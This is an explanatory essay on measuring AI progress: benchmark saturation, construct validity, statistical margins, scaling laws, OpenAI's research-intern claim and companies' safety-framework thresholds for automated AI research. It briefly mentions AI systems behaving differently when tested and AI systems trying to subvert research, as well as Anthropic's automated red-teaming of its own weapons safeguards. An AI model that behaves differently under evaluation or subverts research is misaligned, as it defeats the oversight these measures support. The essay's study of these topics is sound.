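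Older benchmarks were more often saturated, and those written by experts lasted longer. Keeping questions private made little difference to saturation, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Secrecy protects against memorised answers, but a benchmark can still saturate as models become good at the task.

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the first and fifth models by its *standard error*, the typical size of random variation in that gap. If the result is *R*, the saturation index is

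index = e^(−*R*²)

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the random variation. Suppose the top model scores 94% on a 500-question test and the fifth scores 92%. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, so that huge tests don't dominate the results. The index is then 0.93, which they class as very high saturation. With the actual number of questions, it would be 0.21, or low saturation. When they used the actual number for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same class. The ranking is therefore more dependable than the count of 29.

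A test's organisers should decide in advance when to retire it. A reasonable time is when scores are close to the ceiling and the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models is less than about two standard errors, calculated with the actual number of questions. In the example, two standard errors is 3.2 points, so a two-point gap would be a reason to retire the test.

They also need to prepare a replacement early, because the replacement may not stay useful for long either. In late January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Five weeks later, Cotra described the benchmark as nearly saturated.

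Epoch AI thinks the old way of designing benchmarks is obsolete, now that models have saturated tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The old approach used text-only questions that were quick to do, easy to grade, and easier for human experts than for AI. Epoch AI suggests dropping one of these features at a time, although the new tests would take more time and money to make.

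### Does the score predict anything else?

Bean and colleagues carried out the largest review of construct validity in language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, then narrowed them to 2,189 with a keyword search and to 522 with GPT-4o mini. From those, a team of 29 experts selected the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark and reviewed them.

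| What the papers did | Share of 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence that the test was valid | 53.4% |
| Compared the test with others of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Included a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested. 27% of the benchmarks at least partly used whatever questions were easy to get, which can distort what a test measures. For example, the AIME, an American maths competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles large numbers.

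The review has its own weaknesses. When two people reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review may also have missed tests that companies released without peer review. But only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, and disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to explain a figure that low.

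Before seeing any results, researchers should name other tasks that need the ability a marker claims to measure, then test whether the marker's score predicts performance on them. A simple correlation isn't enough, since scores on two maths tests could correlate just because larger models do better on both. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* tries to solve this with a statistical model that separates size from ability. The statistical model predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis better than an existing method based on how performance grows with size. A maths score should likewise predict results on other maths tasks better than a language model's size or overall score does.

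METR's time horizon passes part of this check, because the time a task takes people is a good measure of its difficulty for AI in software, but not in work generally. Nguyen and Fithian found that this time strongly predicts difficulty on METR's software tasks. They also cite a METR study that found little relationship for video understanding, and work by Mertens and colleagues (2026) that found a weak one across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

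Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's time horizons, and closer to them than their own corrected time horizons were. METR's graph may therefore be a better measure of software ability than of task length.

Nobody seems to have done a comparable check for ARC-AGI-3, but a suitable test exists. In Epoch AI's EBR-bench, models play a long strategy board game repeatedly. As of August 2026, they played fairly well at first but improved little, if at all, with practice, though those results predate Astra. If ARC-AGI-3 measures a broad ability to learn from experience, Astra should improve at the board game much more than earlier models did.

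### How big a lead has to be

If a system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, its score might have been different on another 100 questions of the same kind. The standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about nine points here, so it runs from 61% to 79%.

Suppose a rival scores 75% on a different set of 100 questions. The uncertainties in the two scores combine, so the rival's five-point lead has a margin of error of about 12 points in each direction and could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, each system would have to answer about 1,250 questions.

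Testers can reduce the uncertainty with a *paired comparison*, which gives both systems the same questions, so an easy set raises both scores. The result then depends only on the questions that one system solves and the other misses. Suppose both solve the same 68 questions, the leader solves another seven, and its rival solves another two. The last column assumes the same proportions on a larger test.

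| Comparison | Margin with 100 questions | Margin with 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 12.4 points | 6.2 points |
| Same questions | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |

A five-point lead is clearly larger than the margin with 400 shared questions, but with 100 it isn't conclusive even in the best case, where the leader solved every question its rival did, plus five more. When two equally good systems differ on five questions, all five will favor the same system one time in 16.

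Repeated runs show how consistent a system is, but they are a poor substitute for more questions. Six runs on 100 questions produce 600 results. Treating these as 600 separate questions would give a 70% score a margin of error of under four points, which is too narrow because a system tends to pass or fail the same task every time. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. If every set were unanimous, the margin after six runs would be nine points, the same as for a single run.

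Similar tasks cause the same problem. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and a system that can do one task in a family is more likely to do the others. At a 50% success rate, the margin of error would be 6.5 points if all 228 tasks were independent. It would be 11 points if the system passed or failed each family as a whole and the families were equal in size. Test makers should report the number of families as well as the number of tasks.

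### Warning signs and remedies

| Warning sign | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Much lower scores on fresh or reworded questions | Contamination | Use the fresh score and replace the public questions |
| Large gains on a famous test, small gains on similar obscure ones | Training to the test | Add tests that developers haven't targeted |
| Rankings that change with the setup | Harness or effort | Run every model under the same settings and report the range |
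| Good answers marked wrong, or bad ones marked right | Faulty questions or graders | Have people check failures and passes |
| Different behaviour in tests and ordinary use | Awareness of testing | Review the reasoning and use more realistic tasks |
| Top models tied near the ceiling | Saturation | Start a harder test and retire the old one |
| Score doesn't predict results on related tasks | Poor construct validity | Narrow the claim or change the test |
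| Lead smaller than its margin of error | Too few questions | Add questions and use paired comparisons |

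## Using markers to steer a project and the field

Even a marker that passes every check won't steer a project if the team watches its scores every month but has never said which score would make it do something different. The same is true of a company or a government.

### A small set and a written rule

A project needs only a handful of markers. Testing is expensive, and a long list makes a false sign of progress likely. If each marker has a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, a team with 20 independent markers has a 64% chance of seeing at least one, compared with 19% for a team with four.

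The set of markers should cover each ability the team is trying to change, plus the whole job the system is meant to do. It also needs a *reserve marker*, a held-out test run by someone outside the team who reports only the score. Even this marker gradually becomes less reliable if the team checks it every week and keeps whatever changes raise the score.

People can also learn more from markers by reading them together than separately. Chan and colleagues point out that no single measure perfectly tracks the automation of AI research. Heavier use of AI for high-stakes decisions might be harmless by itself, but it raises significant concerns if defects in AI-generated research increase at the same time.

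A decision rule names a marker, a result, a date and an action, such as "If the planning score hasn't risen by four points by 1 September, we drop the planner." The team should write the rule down before testing, because people who have spent six months on an idea can find a reason to discount almost any result.

Fixed dates stop a team from holding its reviews only when the scores look good, but they can leave too little time for testing. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline in order to get better performance out of its models. It then lengthened the interval to six months so that testers wouldn't have to rush.

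### Small runs and scaling laws

Developers can't afford to train a full-sized model for every idea, so they try ideas on small ones first. They usually compare the models' *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted this formula to several hundred training runs:

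loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 411 ÷ *D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Formulas like this are called *scaling laws*.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative computing power | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 8 billion | 1 | 2.87 |
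| 7 billion | 140 billion | About 300 | 2.18 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | About 30,000 | 1.94 |

A developer fits the curve to small training runs and uses it to predict the loss of a large one. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting that model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. To judge a new idea, the developer trains small models with and without it and compares the two curves. Lowering the loss of small models isn't enough, because the curves may cross before full size.

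Loss is only loosely related to what a model can do, because it is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with a given skill such as arithmetic. OpenAI also used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of coding problems. But on a test of judging whether a bet was wise, regardless of whether it paid off, earlier models had got worse as they got larger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecast based on the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

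Two studies from 2025 suggest how often small runs mislead. In *DataDecide*, Ian Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 collections of text to test whether small models could identify the best one. For about 80% of pairs of collections, the one that ranked higher at 150 million parameters was also better at a billion. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried gave better decisions than this ranking for the same computing power. Small models were more informative when the researchers scored them by the probability they assigned to the right answer instead of marking answers right or wrong, which fits Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about strict scoring.

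Being right 80% of the time is useful for choosing data, but guessing would be right half the time, and a model with a billion parameters is still small. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reanalysed existing data on how performance at particular tasks changes with loss, and found a close fit to a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the setup could completely alter the trend.

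Research on sudden abilities has found that two models of the same size can differ by chance, and that a flat score can come just before a jump. A careful developer would therefore test several model sizes, repeat the runs at each size, and use scoring that captures gradual improvement. However, most of this evidence concerns learning to predict text, while many recent gains came from reinforcement learning.

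### Memory or planning: an invented example

This example's team and numbers are invented. The team sells an AI system that does office work, and it can afford one full-sized training run this year. It has two ideas for improving the system. Better memory would let it store and look up what happened in earlier jobs, and better planning would let it draft and revise a plan before acting. The current product has 100 billion parameters and does 58% of the team's 400 test jobs acceptably, compared with 85% for experienced office workers.

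In January the team writes down three rules:

1. The idea that raises the office-job score more goes to full scale, provided its lead is at least five points and its reserve score hasn't fallen.
2. If the lead is smaller, the team tests both ideas again on new jobs.
3. If the full-sized system doesn't beat the current product by at least four points on 1 September, the team drops the idea and reconsiders the other.

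It then tests small versions with a billion parameters.

| Marker | Small baseline | With memory | With planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts after two days | 10% | 55% | 10% |
| Planning puzzles | 30% | 30% | 62% |
| Office jobs | 20% | 20% | 29% |
| Reserve jobs, kept by another department | 18% | 18% | 26% |

Planning comes out nine points ahead. The reserve score also rises, so the team hasn't just trained to the test. The team pays for the full run, and in September the new system completes 59% of the jobs, one percentage point more than the old one.

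The small test was sound, but it was a poor guide to a model a hundred times larger. The full-sized product could already plan, so a better planner added little. The small model could recall facts from memory when asked, but was too weak to look them up unprompted during a job. In the January results, recall improved by 45 points with no net gain in jobs completed, which should have made the team ask whether a stronger model would use its memory better.

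Because of the third rule, the team goes back and tests both ideas at two more sizes, which keeps the mistake from growing. Without the rule, the team might have spent the autumn improving the planner.

| Parameters | Points gained from memory | Points gained from planning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | 9 |
| 3 billion | 2 | 6 |
| 10 billion | 5 | 3 |

Memory's two-point lead at the largest of these sizes is within the margin of error. But the gap between the two ideas has swung by 11 points, and chance would rarely produce a swing of more than about five if the two versions disagree on 10–15% of jobs. If training data grows in proportion to the model, a run at 10 billion parameters takes 1% of the compute of a run at 100 billion. Testing the baseline and both ideas at three sizes would have taken nine small runs and about 3% of the full run's compute. The team should have done these runs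 in January and written a rule about the trend, though even a clear trend wouldn't guarantee that memory helps at full size.

### A design that shows nothing until it is finished

This team could at least see its product working. If tricky cognitive synergy holds for some design, a simpler program will beat the unfinished system at any task, so ordinary markers can't show the system's progress. Goertzel and Wigmore wanted a good test partly to make a convincing case to funders. Without one, funders have to look for evidence that depends less on overall performance.

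The best evidence would probably come from using stand-ins for missing parts. If eight of ten parts exist, people, or programs with access to the right answers, could do the work of the other two. If each finished part works 95% of the time, as in the toy model of ten components, the whole system should succeed about 66% of the time. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, the parts don't work together as the developers think. The funder would also need a control, with the same stand-ins attached to a much simpler program, in case the stand-ins account for most of the success.

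A funder can also ask for tests of pairs of parts. Ten parts make 45 pairs, and if the design relies on cooperation, the parts in at least some pairs should do better together than separately. The developers should say which pairs, and by how much, before they connect the parts.

In the discussion under the essay, Goertzel mentioned another source of evidence. Researchers can look inside an AI as it runs, make small adjustments and watch the effects, which a neuropsychologist can't easily do with a patient. Developers could therefore predict what should happen inside the system as well as what it should achieve.

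Richard Loosemore feared that a small improvement in behaviour could require a huge change in the mechanism. The programmers would keep tuning the system without making progress, and nobody would know why. A funder could ask for a log of how much each month's adjustments helped. Several months without improvement wouldn't prove that the design is wrong, but they would be a reason to withhold the next payment until the developers explain them.

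None of this is as convincing as a working system. A funder who accepts such evidence should release the money in stages and get the developers to say in advance which result would make them give up. If they can't name one, the funder cannot tell a nearly complete design from one that will never work.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points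 out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result.

Much of the evidence concerns how heavily researchers use AI. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and those at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. The number of experiments per person was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, though the company also had much more computing power. An agent that works for eight hours and fails adds as much to the 3.1 figure as one that succeeds. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

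Success rates are better evidence. OpenAI used an AI to classify whether agents had done what researchers asked, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and those tasks are shorter than the ones the definition covers, which take a few days. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of multi-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

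The claim is still defensible because "under human direction" allows people to step in as often as they like, but that also makes it a weak test. The definition includes no success rate, limit on interventions or list of tasks, so almost any useful research agent could meet it. OpenAI could have specified a hundred jobs of two or three days each, limited how often a researcher could help, and had outsiders compare the results with those of human interns.

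There is still time to do this for the second goal. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the planned AI researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI already has one relevant marker, the share of its agents' output that is high-level planning, which was still minimal in August. That share would have to rise a lot, but it could rise because researchers hand over bad plans, so outsiders would also need to grade the plans.

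A smaller goal of Anthropic's shows how to do better. In February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method for getting around its own safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as much as all the participants in its *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the deadline of 1 January 2027, the planned comparison and the company's "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic reported completing the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties on its biological-weapons safeguards that ran from April to September. It graded its own work here too, but it had chosen the comparison in advance and could have failed to meet the standard.

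### Thresholds that create duties

The largest AI companies also publish *safety frameworks*, policies that set out what they will do when their models become dangerous enough. Each framework has *capability thresholds*, which work like a project's decision rules. All three frameworks below include a threshold for automated AI research.

| Framework | Threshold for AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
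| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, first level | AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates |
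| Google DeepMind, September 2025, second level | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to reduce the risks sufficiently before it deploys a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must start doing this during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. For self-improvement at that level, the April 2025 version also commits OpenAI to halting development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company hadn't yet worked out what those safeguards would be. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

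Google DeepMind's two levels mainly determine how strongly it protects its models from theft, with stricter security at the second level. It also reviews the risks of using such models widely inside the company, which is sensible because a system can speed up research without being sold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines its threshold most precisely. Suppose that in a normal year Anthropic triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean making two years' gains in one, or an 81-fold gain. This differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the effort doesn't necessarily double the results. Progress must also be at least twice the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

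Once Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to do ambitious research on security and to log all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for threats from people or AI systems. It will also test its models' behaviour systematically and publish reports on this work that at least one independent expert has reviewed. Its recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter, including that not even a company's chief executive should be able to use the company's models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

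### How Anthropic reached its threshold

The events of 2026 show how hard it is to apply even a precise threshold.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic decides that Claude Opus 4.6 hasn't crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but says this is getting harder to rule out |
| April | It rewords the threshold, because readers could take "doubling" to mean researchers' productivity |
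| August | It reports that leading indicators point to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 2 November | It tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR says Anthropic's models may plausibly have crossed it by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2 doesn't meet it, but that this is uncertain |
| 10 November | It tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models |

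Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements can both be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

The August figure was close to the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the numbers in Anthropic's private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's separate public assessment of the acceleration that the threshold had been crossed by November.

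This disagreement is partly about measurement. The confidence interval for METR's main estimate of the acceleration extended well below and above 2, so the estimate could not show which side the true figure was on. A better rule would phase in the duties, starting when the interval first includes the threshold. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter duties might be sensible.

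The policy lets Anthropic act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This is a strength because a benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research has happened. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterward. But a decision based on expectations depends on forecasts, and Zinner notes that Anthropic had METR leave out its forecasts for future models. Outsiders therefore know the decision but can't check the reasons for it.

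Meeting a threshold should also have a consequence. On 10 November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met this threshold. Later that month its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. These steps slow the company down more than the plans listed in its policy, which don't include a pause. Under the policy, Anthropic does commit to delays if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained.

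A requirement that applies to one model may only shift work to other models, as OpenAI's experience shows. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments because of early signs that it might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The following week, the computing power OpenAI gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but it gave 17% more to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI released Astra in September with the Critical rating, so reaching that level doesn't by itself prevent a release.

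Companies also decide for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. Anthropic requires an outside review if a model crosses the threshold and the public report leaves out important evidence. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and they publish their criticisms, but the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

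Outside review can still find serious problems. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them.

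### Do public markers speed up the race?

People who publish markers hope to warn the public and guide policy, but competitors also read them. A famous test gives every developer the same target, and a high score attracts customers and investment. A goal with a target date, such as OpenAI's, also lets rivals know when they need to be ready.

Anthropic cut evidence from METR's assessment on the grounds that it would help competitors. The company has a commercial interest in secrecy, but the worry is plausible. Detailed results can show which kinds of research AI speeds up most, and a rival could then copy the approach.

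Public markers could also weaken a developer's promise to delay. Anthropic's commitment to delay lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead. If a rival publishes a high score, Anthropic could decide that it has lost that lead and stop delaying, even if the score is inflated.

But developers would compete even without public markers. They have their own tests and a lot of money at stake, and they can try one another's products. Hiding the results would keep much more information from governments and the public than from rivals. OpenAI argues that the law should require companies to track publicly how close they are to AI that improves itself.

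Developers' restraint may also depend on public evidence about their competitors. In its policy, Anthropic promises to follow its stricter recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Such promises mean little unless companies can see what their competitors' models can do and how carefully those competitors handle them. A company that wrongly believes it is behind may also rush unnecessarily.

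Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger, and measuring it would be difficult because the companies that publish markers are also the ones racing. The answer probably depends on what people publish. The finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed gives governments a warning without showing competitors how to achieve the same speedup. A breakdown of which experiments agents do best would be more useful to competitors and less useful to most of the public.

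Chan and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive measures, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. The measures could include how companies divide their computing power, what share of their research budgets goes to capital, such as chips, rather than staff, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. The totals would show whether the field is speeding up but not who is ahead. Chan and colleagues also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. If customers and governments paid attention to that comparison, companies would have a reason to compete on safety as well as speed.
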